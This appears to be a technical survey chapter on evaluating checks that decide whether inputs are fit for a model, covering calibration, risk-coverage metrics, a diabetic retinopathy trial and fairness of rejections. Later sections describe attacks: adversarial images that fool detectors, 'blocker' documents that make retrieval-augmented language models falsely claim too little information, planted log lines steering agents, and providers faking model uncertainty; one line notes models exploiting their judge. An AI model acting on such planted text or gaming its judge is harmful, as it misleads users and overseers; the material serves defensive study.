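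A developer who tests only how well a model detects foreign images, or only how well it ranks its own mistakes, can pick the wrong model. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training of an image classifier with a method that pastes together pieces of different training images. The pasting method was better at detecting foreign images but worse at ranking the classifier's own mistakes. To compare the models overall, the researchers extended the usual error measure to count accepted foreign images as well as wrong answers. Ordinary training did better on this combined measure, which, like their F1 score, relies on thresholds chosen in hindsight.

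### Calibration on a small table

Suppose a check gives only three different scores to the 1,000 test inputs, 900 of which are fit.

| Score | Inputs | Fit | Share that are fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 784 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 36 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

A reliability diagram plots, for each score the check gives, the share of inputs with that score that are fit for the task. If the check is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the share equals the score. Here all three points lie above the diagonal, so the scores are too low.

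Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each row, which here is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.04. The Brier score, here 0.057, is the average of (s − y)², where y is 1 for a fit input and 0 for an unfit one. Lower is better for both.

A check that ignores its inputs and gives every one a score of 0.9, the share that are fit, is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. It is also useless, because no threshold on its scores can separate fit inputs from unfit ones. The Brier score does reflect this difference, since the constant check gets 0.090, which is worse than 0.057. Developers should always report the constant check's result beside that of the real check.

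Replacing the three scores with 0.98, 0.80 and 0.36 would also reduce the ECE on these inputs to 0. But the Brier score would improve only from 0.057 to 0.055, because most of it comes from fit and unfit inputs that share a score. A developer can read the scores as probabilities only if they are calibrated. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats calibration as separate from how well a score ranks inputs.

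ECE can miss errors near the decision threshold, where they matter most. When scores vary continuously, the developer groups them into bins, and *ShiftGuard* uses 15 of equal width. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so scores of 0.94 and 0.999 fall in the same bin even though the retake threshold of 0.99 lies between them. If most inputs are fit, that bin may hold nearly all the inputs. Finer bins near the threshold help, but they need enough data. If the true share of fit inputs is 80%, chance typically moves the observed share by about 4 percentage points either way in a bin of 100 inputs, and by about 13 in a bin of ten.

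*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a developer needs, called target calibration error. The developer sets a threshold for each of several target error rates, then averages how far the actual rates are from the targets. If the targets are 2%, 5% and 10% and the actual rates on new data are 3%, 7% and 10%, the target calibration error is 1 percentage point.

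### Error at every level of coverage

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted inputs against coverage, the fraction of inputs accepted. The system accepts inputs in order of score, from highest to lowest. If the score is good, the curve stays low for most of its length and climbs at the end, when the system accepts the inputs it should have rejected.

The usual summary is the area under this curve (AURC), the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that AURC can favour a system that is worse in every respect. In this invented example, two systems each answer ten questions, and each system's answers are ranked from most to least confident. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

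| System | Wrong answers, by rank | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System B is less accurate than System A and ranks its answers less well, yet its AURC is better because A's top-ranked answer is a mistake. When A has accepted only that answer, its error rate is 100%, and the mistake still counts toward the error rate at every higher coverage, which raises the average. Moving a mistake from second place to first adds 0.100 to the AURC, but moving one from tenth to ninth adds only 0.011.

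Traub and colleagues' replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. In the example, moving a mistake up one place then adds 0.010 wherever it happens, and system A comes out ahead. AUGRC is the average share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, and for a model with accuracy p it equals

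(1 − AUROC) × p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)².

In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. In one case, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking got the better AURC because the other method made a handful of confident "mistakes" on images that turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This is a serious concern for input checks, because expert graders often disagree about whether a photograph is readable.

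Researchers have only partly adopted AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. Shin and Kim put AUGRC second, after "excess" AURC, which is AURC minus the area a perfect ranking would have. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but did not make it a main measure. In that study, AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91 with excess AURC.

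*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that AUGRC ranks two scores from the same model exactly as AUROC does, because p is the same for both. The same is true of two input checks on one test set if an error means accepting an unfit input, because the share of fit inputs then replaces p and is the same for both checks. AUGRC is more informative when the answering models also differ. Small test sets still need care, because *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) shows that the method of adding up the area can change a comparison.

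None of these areas under the curve accounts for how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC when their errors differ in seriousness, and that weighting errors by seriousness can reverse a ranking. If one system misses severe disease at the same confidence ranks where another makes needless referrals, their risk-coverage curves are identical. A clinic choosing a system should therefore compare the total harm from errors at the threshold it intends to use, and leave the area metrics to people developing new methods.

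A model trained to abstain in its own words usually has no threshold to vary, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) suggests comparing such models at matched coverage. If the trained model answers 60% of questions, the developer adjusts the other model's threshold until it also answers 60%, then compares their error rates. A model that always abstains can't be compared this way because, as Terven and colleagues note, its error rate among answered questions is undefined. A results table should list its coverage as zero rather than leave a blank that readers might take for a perfect score.

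### Finding out about rejected inputs

Every input in a test set has a label, but in daily use there is often no record of whether someone could have read a rejected photograph or whether the eye was healthy.

The best remedy is to have people examine a random sample of both the inputs the check rejected and those it accepted. Retinal Physician describes a related audit in English retinal screening, where people re-read a random 10% of the cases that software has cleared. A flat 10% sample can be too small to find false acceptances. In the running example, the check accepted 865 inputs, 10 of them unfit. About a third of the time, a random tenth of these would include none of the 10, and the check would appear to have made no false acceptances. Sampling low-scoring accepted inputs more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this, makes better use of the same effort. Following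 up patients can also help, as it did in Looker and colleagues' study of Scottish patients.

Another approach is to have the model answer on rejected inputs without anyone acting on the answers. This shows what the check prevented, but it is a weak test of whether the inputs were fit. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the AI flagged no photograph as poor, while human checkers found 18.6% ungradable. The published results with and without the poor images differ by 62 cases. The AI agreed with the human graders on 58 of those, the same number as a program that always reported "no disease" would have. It found two of the four cases with disease. The graders' own verdicts on such images are also doubtful.

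If nobody can establish the truth about the rejected cases, the developer can still bound the accuracy by counting all of them as right, then all as wrong. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the pessimistic version, known as "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the conventional sensitivity, which leaves out inconclusive results, was 97.0%, close to the best case of 97.4% and well above the worst case of 84.8%.

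### The IDx-DR trial with every patient counted

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorize IDx-DR. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for disease serious enough to need a specialist. Those figures cover 819 of the 892 patients who completed the trial. The AI rejected the images of another 33 patients as too poor, and the remaining 40 had no complete expert grading to compare with.

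Experts graded the 33 rejected patients from separate photographs taken by professional photographers, and found that 10 had the disease and 23 did not. The results in the table are recalculated from the raw counts, so they differ slightly from the published percentages, which come from a statistical model.

| Treatment of the 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
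| All counted as right | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |
| All counted as wrong | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| All referred to a specialist | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

Counting them all as wrong puts the sensitivity below the trial's goal of 85%. If the clinic refers everyone without a usable image, though, the bottom row describes what happens to patients, and the rejections lead to 23 needless referrals. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, counted ungradable patients as positive under a rule set in advance, because national guidelines call for referring them. Setting the rule in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever row looks best.

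Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the experts would have contradicted the AI on all 40 patients who had no expert grading. Under this assumption, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%.

The trial's gradable share of 96.1% is the share of patients with a complete expert grading who eventually got a result from the AI, counted after any repeat photographs or drops to widen the pupil. About 35% of participants needed at least one more attempt at the photographs, and 23.6% needed drops. A clinic that can't offer either should expect to turn away far more than 4%. Because the trial had few rejections, the choice of row changes its results by only a few points. The choice matters far more in the German study, where a third of patients got no result from IDx-DR.

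Many studies still use only the top row. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* reports that most of the studies it reviewed left out images that human graders found ungradable. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* also left them out, on the grounds that they could distort the assessment of the AI. This is reasonable for measuring how well the AI reads good images, but a health service wants to know what happens to everyone who comes for screening.

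Exclusions can also distort comparisons between products. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with RetCAD after removing patients whose images were rejected: 84 by IDx-DR, 21 more by RetCAD and 2 by the graders. Results from the remaining 758 patients could not show which system handled difficult images better.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the full table. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a six-cell version: positive, inconclusive and negative results, each for patients with and without the disease. Readers can then calculate every row themselves.

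### Who gets rejected

The overall false rejection rate can be low even when the rate for some groups of people is high. Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that withholding uncertain answers usually raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that accuracy may even fall for the groups the model already served worst.

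The choice of score affects how much coverage differs between groups, but not predictably. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image models on photographs of birds, some of them against an unusual background, such as a water bird on land. They set thresholds meant to accept about 80% of images. When the score was the gap between the two highest class scores, coverage of the worst-off group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. When they used the highest class score alone, the shortfall was 4 to 6 points, but overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in varied settings, the same change improved coverage much less and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

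Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with one that had random noise added. Rejecting inputs at random treats all groups alike, so adding noise will narrow almost any coverage gap, but it also lets more errors through. A fairer score therefore has to do better than added noise. For one of the three models on the second dataset, adding noise did at least as well as the score meant to be fairer.

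If some groups have more unfit inputs than others, an input check should not aim to pass the same share from each group. *Retinograd-AI*, which checks the quality of a type of retinal image used in inherited eye disease, passed 39.0% of images from patients under 15 and 82.5% from those aged 30 to 50. It passed 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian patients. These figures don't show whether the check was unfair to some groups or their images were worse. To find out, the developer needs graders to label images from each group as fit or unfit, and can then compare how often the check rejects fit images in each group.

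The IDx-DR trial has a similar ambiguity. About 13% of Black participants were missing from the main analysis, compared with 6% of White participants. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the difference by race as not significant, but a simple comparison of these two groups suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants were missing because the AI rejected their images or because the expert grading was incomplete, so the gap can't be attributed to the quality check. Patients with clouding of the lens were about six times as likely to be missing, which may account for part of the gap.

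Measuring the gap between groups only among accepted cases doesn't work. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system optimized on such a measure can learn to hide the real disparity. Error rates are also uncertain for small groups. If a check rejects 5 of 100 fit inputs from one group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

### Defects the check has never met

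A test set made from the same defects as the training set shows how well the check learned those defects. Results for defects held back from training, such as glare, need to be reported separately. Suppose a check accepts 10% of unfit inputs with familiar defects and 40% of those with glare. If glare makes up a tenth of the unfit test inputs, the average is 13%, which makes the problem with glare easy to miss.

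The developer should also include a harmless form of each new defect, so that they can apply the discrimination measure from the experiments with cut spectra.

The developer has to fix every setting before looking at these results. If the developer adjusts the check after seeing how it handles glare, glare is no longer new to it, and the next test needs a different defect. Shin and Kim froze all of their error detector's settings before testing it under changed conditions. Sahoo and colleagues fixed their scores and thresholds before the final test, but disclosed that they had already run one test set once while checking their software.

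### Errors by the judge

When a model replies in its own words, researchers have to decide whether a reply such as "this is probably melanoma, but I would need to see the image" counts as abstaining. They often use another language model to judge this, and that model's mistakes affect the measured result.

Suppose a model abstains on 90% of unfit inputs and 5% of fit ones. The judge recognises 90% of abstentions but mistakes 5% of ordinary answers for abstentions. The measured false rejection rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.25%, nearly twice the true 5%. The measured abstention rate on unfit inputs is 81.5% instead of 90%. The sum of the two error rates, false rejections and missed unfit inputs, is therefore measured as about 28% when it is really 15%.

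A few hundred hand-labelled replies are enough to roughly estimate the judge's error rates. The formula for the share of unfit inputs can then also correct the rate the judge reports. For a reported rate of 9.25%, (0.0925 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.05) gives the true 5%. The sample should include both fit and unfit inputs, because the judge may make more mistakes on one than the other.

It is better still to rely less on a judge. Liang and colleagues trained their model to say "I don't know" in a fixed format that ordinary code could detect, so they needed a language model only to judge whether the explanation was right. They used a small, strict judge during training and a stronger one, OpenAI's o4-mini, for the final evaluation. Using different judges is sensible because a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that rewards it. They acknowledge that both judges may be biased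 and may miss some valid explanations.

Claude's contradictory replies in Vohra's test showed that a fixed format still has to record what the user or the next program will act on.

### What to state in a report on a check

- The task for which inputs had to be fit, who labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed
- The share of unfit inputs in the test set, and the share expected in use
- Both error rates as counts, beside the results of accepting everything and rejecting everything
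- The threshold, how the developer chose it, and whether the counts are per image, per patient or per attempt
- A reliability diagram and Brier score for the adequacy score, separate from those for the answers
- What happened to rejected inputs, and the results with all of them counted as right and as wrong
- False rejection rates for each group of people, and both error rates for each kind of defect, including kinds absent from training
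- The judge's error rates on replies labelled by hand, if a language model did the judging

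## Deliberate manipulation of the check

When a check decides what a system will act on, some people gain by fooling it. A supplier may want a payment system to accept a doctored invoice, and a restaurant owner may want a review summariser to report that it has too little information about the kitchen. Error rates measured on ordinary inputs are a poor guide to how well a check resists manipulation. A false acceptance rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying until the check accepts a bad input, then reuse that input.

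### Making foreign images look familiar

A detector for inputs unlike the training data gives each image a score that depends on all its pixels. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out which tiny changes would raise the score most. The altered image can look the same to a person.

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested such changes on models trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. The foreign images came from six other collections. The table shows the AUROC when the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255.

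| Score | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Distance to the boundaries between classes | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The same distance with ROSS, their defence | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.03 means the detector almost always rated the altered foreign images as more familiar than real familiar ones. Reversing its verdicts wouldn't help, because the attacker could then submit the foreign image unaltered.

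ROSS makes 25 copies of the image, adds random noise to each and takes the median of their scores. It also gives a bonus to images whose scores are high and vary little across the copies, since foreign images' scores tend to vary more. This recovers much of the loss from small changes but not from large ones. At 8 levels, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 82% of altered foreign images and 40% of unaltered ones. On a harder set with 100 classes, no version of ROSS did better than chance at 8 levels.

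The noise also makes the detector worse on unaltered images. With another base score, increasing the noise fourfold raised the AUROC on the most heavily altered images from 0.19 to 0.54, but lowered it on unaltered images from 0.91 to 0.85.

Even these results may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacks in the main tests targeted the underlying score and not ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues tried one attack aimed at ROSS, with only five noisy copies and changes of up to 4 levels, and found it weaker than the standard attack. Attackers who couldn't see inside the model also failed to lower ROSS's performance reliably with changes of up to 8 levels. Keeping the model private therefore helps, but strangers can still experiment if a service lets them upload files and see the verdict.

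### Training against attacks in both directions

The same technique can make a familiar image look foreign, so that the check rejects a perfectly good scan. Some early defences trained only on altered foreign images and left this direction open. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, describe a training loss that covers both:

E_in[max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y)] + λ E_out[max_δ CE(f(x′ + δ), u)].

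This is the outlier-exposure loss from earlier, with λ as the weight on outliers, except that every training example first receives the most harmful small change δ. The paper's own method, HALO, has separate terms for altered and unaltered images, so a developer can adjust the balance between them. Its AUROC was higher than the next best method's by 3.15 percentage points on unaltered images, 8.99 when the attacker made familiar images look foreign, and 6.79 when the attacker made foreign images look familiar.

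Even detectors built to resist manipulation perform much worse under attack. *RODEO* (2025) reports a detector that learns one class of object and flags everything else. Its average AUROC was 0.874 on unaltered images and 0.693 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that rejecting everything that shows signs of tampering raises needless alarms for familiar images with small alterations. This policy would also give an attacker an easy way to block good images. Rejection may still be right for a payment system, where tampering is itself a reason to stop, but the check should then report suspected tampering rather than poor image quality.

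### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. The usual method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common verdict. *Position* (2025) gives the size of change covered as

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious lower estimate of how often the winning verdict appears, p₂ is a cautious upper estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

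Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the verdict is "familiar" for at least 90% of the noisy copies and "foreign" for at most 10%. Then r is about 0.32, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image, shifts each value by about 1.5 levels out of 255, whereas the strongest attack in the table above allowed shifts of up to 8 levels.

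*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) extended such guarantees to detectors of foreign images without retraining the classifier. Its results, averaged over the detection measures, were about 13% better than those of earlier approaches on the ten-class photographs and 5% better on the 100-class set.

A certificate guarantees that the verdict will stay the same, not that it is right. A check that rejects everything has a perfect certificate, since no change to the input can alter its verdict. Reports of certified results therefore need to include error rates on ordinary inputs.

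### Making a system report too little information

A language model may answer questions using documents found by searching a collection. If outsiders can add to that collection, as they can with web pages or customer reviews, they can try to stop the model from answering.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) used a single "blocker" document per question to stop a system from answering. The system retrieved five documents, so at most one was hostile. The attackers could only ask questions, read the replies and edit their own document, without seeing which models the system used or what the other documents contained. Six small and medium-sized models stopped answering 31% to 69% of the questions they had answered before when the blockers were meant to make them reply that the context lacked enough information.

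A false claim that the documents don't contain the answer is harder to notice than a false answer. A user can look up a wrong date, but this claim gives them no specific fact to check, and honest systems often say the same thing when it is true.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure. The attack uses documents containing invented disagreement or doubt about the answer, and the model responds with a fluent discussion that never commits to one. Across three sets of questions and three small models, another language model judged between 80% and 98% of responses to be evasive in this way, while open refusals stayed below 15%. A developer who monitors only the refusal rate could miss the attack.

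Defences that worked well against the 2024 documents did little against the 2026 ones:

| Defence | Shafran and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flag text that a language model finds improbable | Blockers stood out almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95) | AUROC from 0.20 to 0.76, depending on the questions |
| Reword the user's question | Success fell to between 2% and 16% | Success stayed between 84% and 95% |
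| Retrieve ten documents instead of three or four | Success fell from 72% to 26% on one model and from 60% to 51% on another | Success rose slightly on all three models |

The difference in the first row comes from how each attack produced its text. The 2024 attack replaced words one at a time until the model stopped answering, which left gibberish. The 2026 attack used documents written by a language model, so they read normally. For one set of financial questions, they looked more natural than the genuine documents.

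Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in its documents had mixed results. In a test with only 20 questions, a method called SecAlign cut the success rate of the "not enough information" blockers from 35–60% to 5–15%. Another method, StruQ, made the same attack more successful on all three models. The blockers contain no instructions, which may be why a defence against instructions can fail.

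It is unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to block. Blockers built for one small model stopped at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also stopped at most 19% on the other small models. The low figures may show only that blockers transfer poorly between models. Blockers that Shafran and colleagues built directly against larger models stopped three of ten questions each on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o. The researchers consider their evidence on larger models inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues report that their documents also worked on commercial models without adjustment, in a limited test that included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the weakness persisted in some models from 2025. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

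### How training for abstention can widen the opening

If a model has learned to abstain when its sources seem thin or contradictory, an attacker can trigger this behaviour by making the evidence look doubtful. The attacker doesn't have to get the model to accept a false claim about the subject.

A strict threshold makes it easier for an attacker to force a rejection. Suppose a set of documents has an adequacy score of 0.97. The attacker has to lower the score by just over 0.33 if the threshold is 0.64, but by only just over 0.02 if it is 0.95. Loosening the threshold makes the opposite attack easier, because an unfit input then needs a smaller increase in its score to pass.

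There is little direct evidence for this effect. Shafran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models, and Llama-2, which ranked as the most trustworthy of the three on a broad safety benchmark, was also the easiest to block. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and rankings on other safety benchmarks showed no consistent relationship with resistance to blocking. Neither team trained a model to abstain more often and then measured whether it became easier to block.

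Matched pairs of training examples are a plausible remedy. In one example, the documents contain the answer, but an extra document claims that nobody knows it. The other has the same extra document but lacks the passage with the answer. A model that abstains whenever a document expresses doubt will get the first example wrong. The developer should hold back some styles of false doubt for testing, because attackers will not limit themselves to the ones in the training set.

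### Planted observations

An agent usually learns about its environment by reading text, such as a log, a web page or the output of a command. Anyone else who can write that text can also influence the check. A false "backup complete" line could lead the agent to delete the only copy of a database, and a false notice of a code freeze could stop it from doing legitimate work.

Checking inputs for contradictions gives limited protection. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack on document-search systems in which one short passage mentions the true answer and denies it in favour of a false one, presenting the conflict as already settled. An agent could encounter the same trick in a note claiming that an earlier warning was a mistake.

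The sounder approach is to read each important fact from a source that the other party cannot write to.

| Precondition | Report that someone could plant | Safer source |
|---|---|---|
| The backup finished | A line in a shared log | The backup service's own record, or a test restore |
| The code freeze is over | A comment on the task | A setting that only the release manager can change |
| The customer has paid | A receipt attached to an email | The bank's transaction record |
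| The file is unchanged | A checksum stored beside the file | A checksum that the agent's software saved earlier |

Two reports count as independent confirmation only if different people control them. A log and a checksum in the same shared folder may both come from one attacker.

Exact tests need the same care. In the file-moving example, `test -d archive` also succeeds if "archive" is a link to a folder elsewhere. Before moving private files, the software should find out where the link leads and who owns that folder. Where possible, it should also test the condition as part of the move, since an attacker may change the folder between a separate check and the move.

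Ordinary software can reduce the model's exposure further by reading a protected record and passing on only the result, such as "freeze: yes", so the model never receives any persuasive text around the fact. This works for facts that someone has listed in advance. For open-ended web research, there may be no protected source, in which case the agent should avoid taking irreversible actions based on what it reads.

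### A provider that pretends to be unsure

Like outsiders, the organization running a check may have a reason to manipulate it. Openly refusing certain customers could break discrimination law, so a lender that doesn't want them could instead report that its model is "uncertain" about them and send them into a slow manual review that many will abandon.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can build such false uncertainty into a model. The provider trains the model normally on most people, but for the targeted group it rewards probabilities that only slightly favour the right answer. In the paper's loan experiment, the target was about 60% for the right answer. The model still predicted repayment correctly for 94% of the group, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong. But a rule that withholds any prediction below, say, 80% confidence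 would turn most of the group away.

The manipulation is visible in the model's calibration, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, before and after the manipulation. The last column shows the gap for predictions at the confidence level chosen for the targeted group.

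| Task | Targeted group | Overall accuracy | ECE | Gap at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 91.7% to 91.8% | 0.009 to 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0% to 84.9% | 0.011 to 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9% to 57.0% | 0.067 to 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 84.0% to 83.9% | 0.066 to 0.182 | 0.58 |

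The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is a weak test for manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, and both the loan model and the income model would pass at the upper limit. The ECE is also an average, so manipulating a small group of inputs changes it little. Willow trees make up only 1% of the test images, so changing the model's confidence on them alone could move the ECE by at most 0.02. Most of the rise in ECE must have come from other images. A provider that kept the model well calibrated on those images would raise the ECE much less.

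The proposed audit therefore examines each confidence level separately. It also uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. This stops the provider from inventing better-looking scores but lets it keep the model secret.

1. The provider commits to a model, which fixes its contents without showing them.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the provider proves that the committed model produced each prediction.
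3. The provider proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit at every confidence level.
4. The auditor learns whether the model passed and nothing else about it.

On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan case, or about an hour for the 9,000 reference cases. For the face model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or about 18 days for 4,741 photographs. The method is practical for small models that use tabular data but slow for large image models.

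The gap also largely disappears from the audit's results if the reference data contains few people from the targeted group. An auditor who doesn't know which group is targeted therefore needs broad data that the provider has not seen. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) makes the related point that auditing a model on a fixed dataset can fail to guarantee fairness if the population later changes.

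The method assumes that an honest model would be well calibrated, so a failed audit justifies investigation but does not prove intent. Confidence levels with few reference cases can also exceed the limit by chance. A provider can make the manipulation harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but the targeted group's confidence then overlaps more with everyone else's, so the threshold separates them less well.

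A provider that passes can still reject people dishonestly. The proof concerns the committed model, so customers also need assurance that the same model handles their applications. Without changing the model, a provider could apply a stricter threshold to some people or claim that their documents were unreadable. An auditor can look for this by comparing false rejection rates between groups, which requires the actual decisions and the rejected files.
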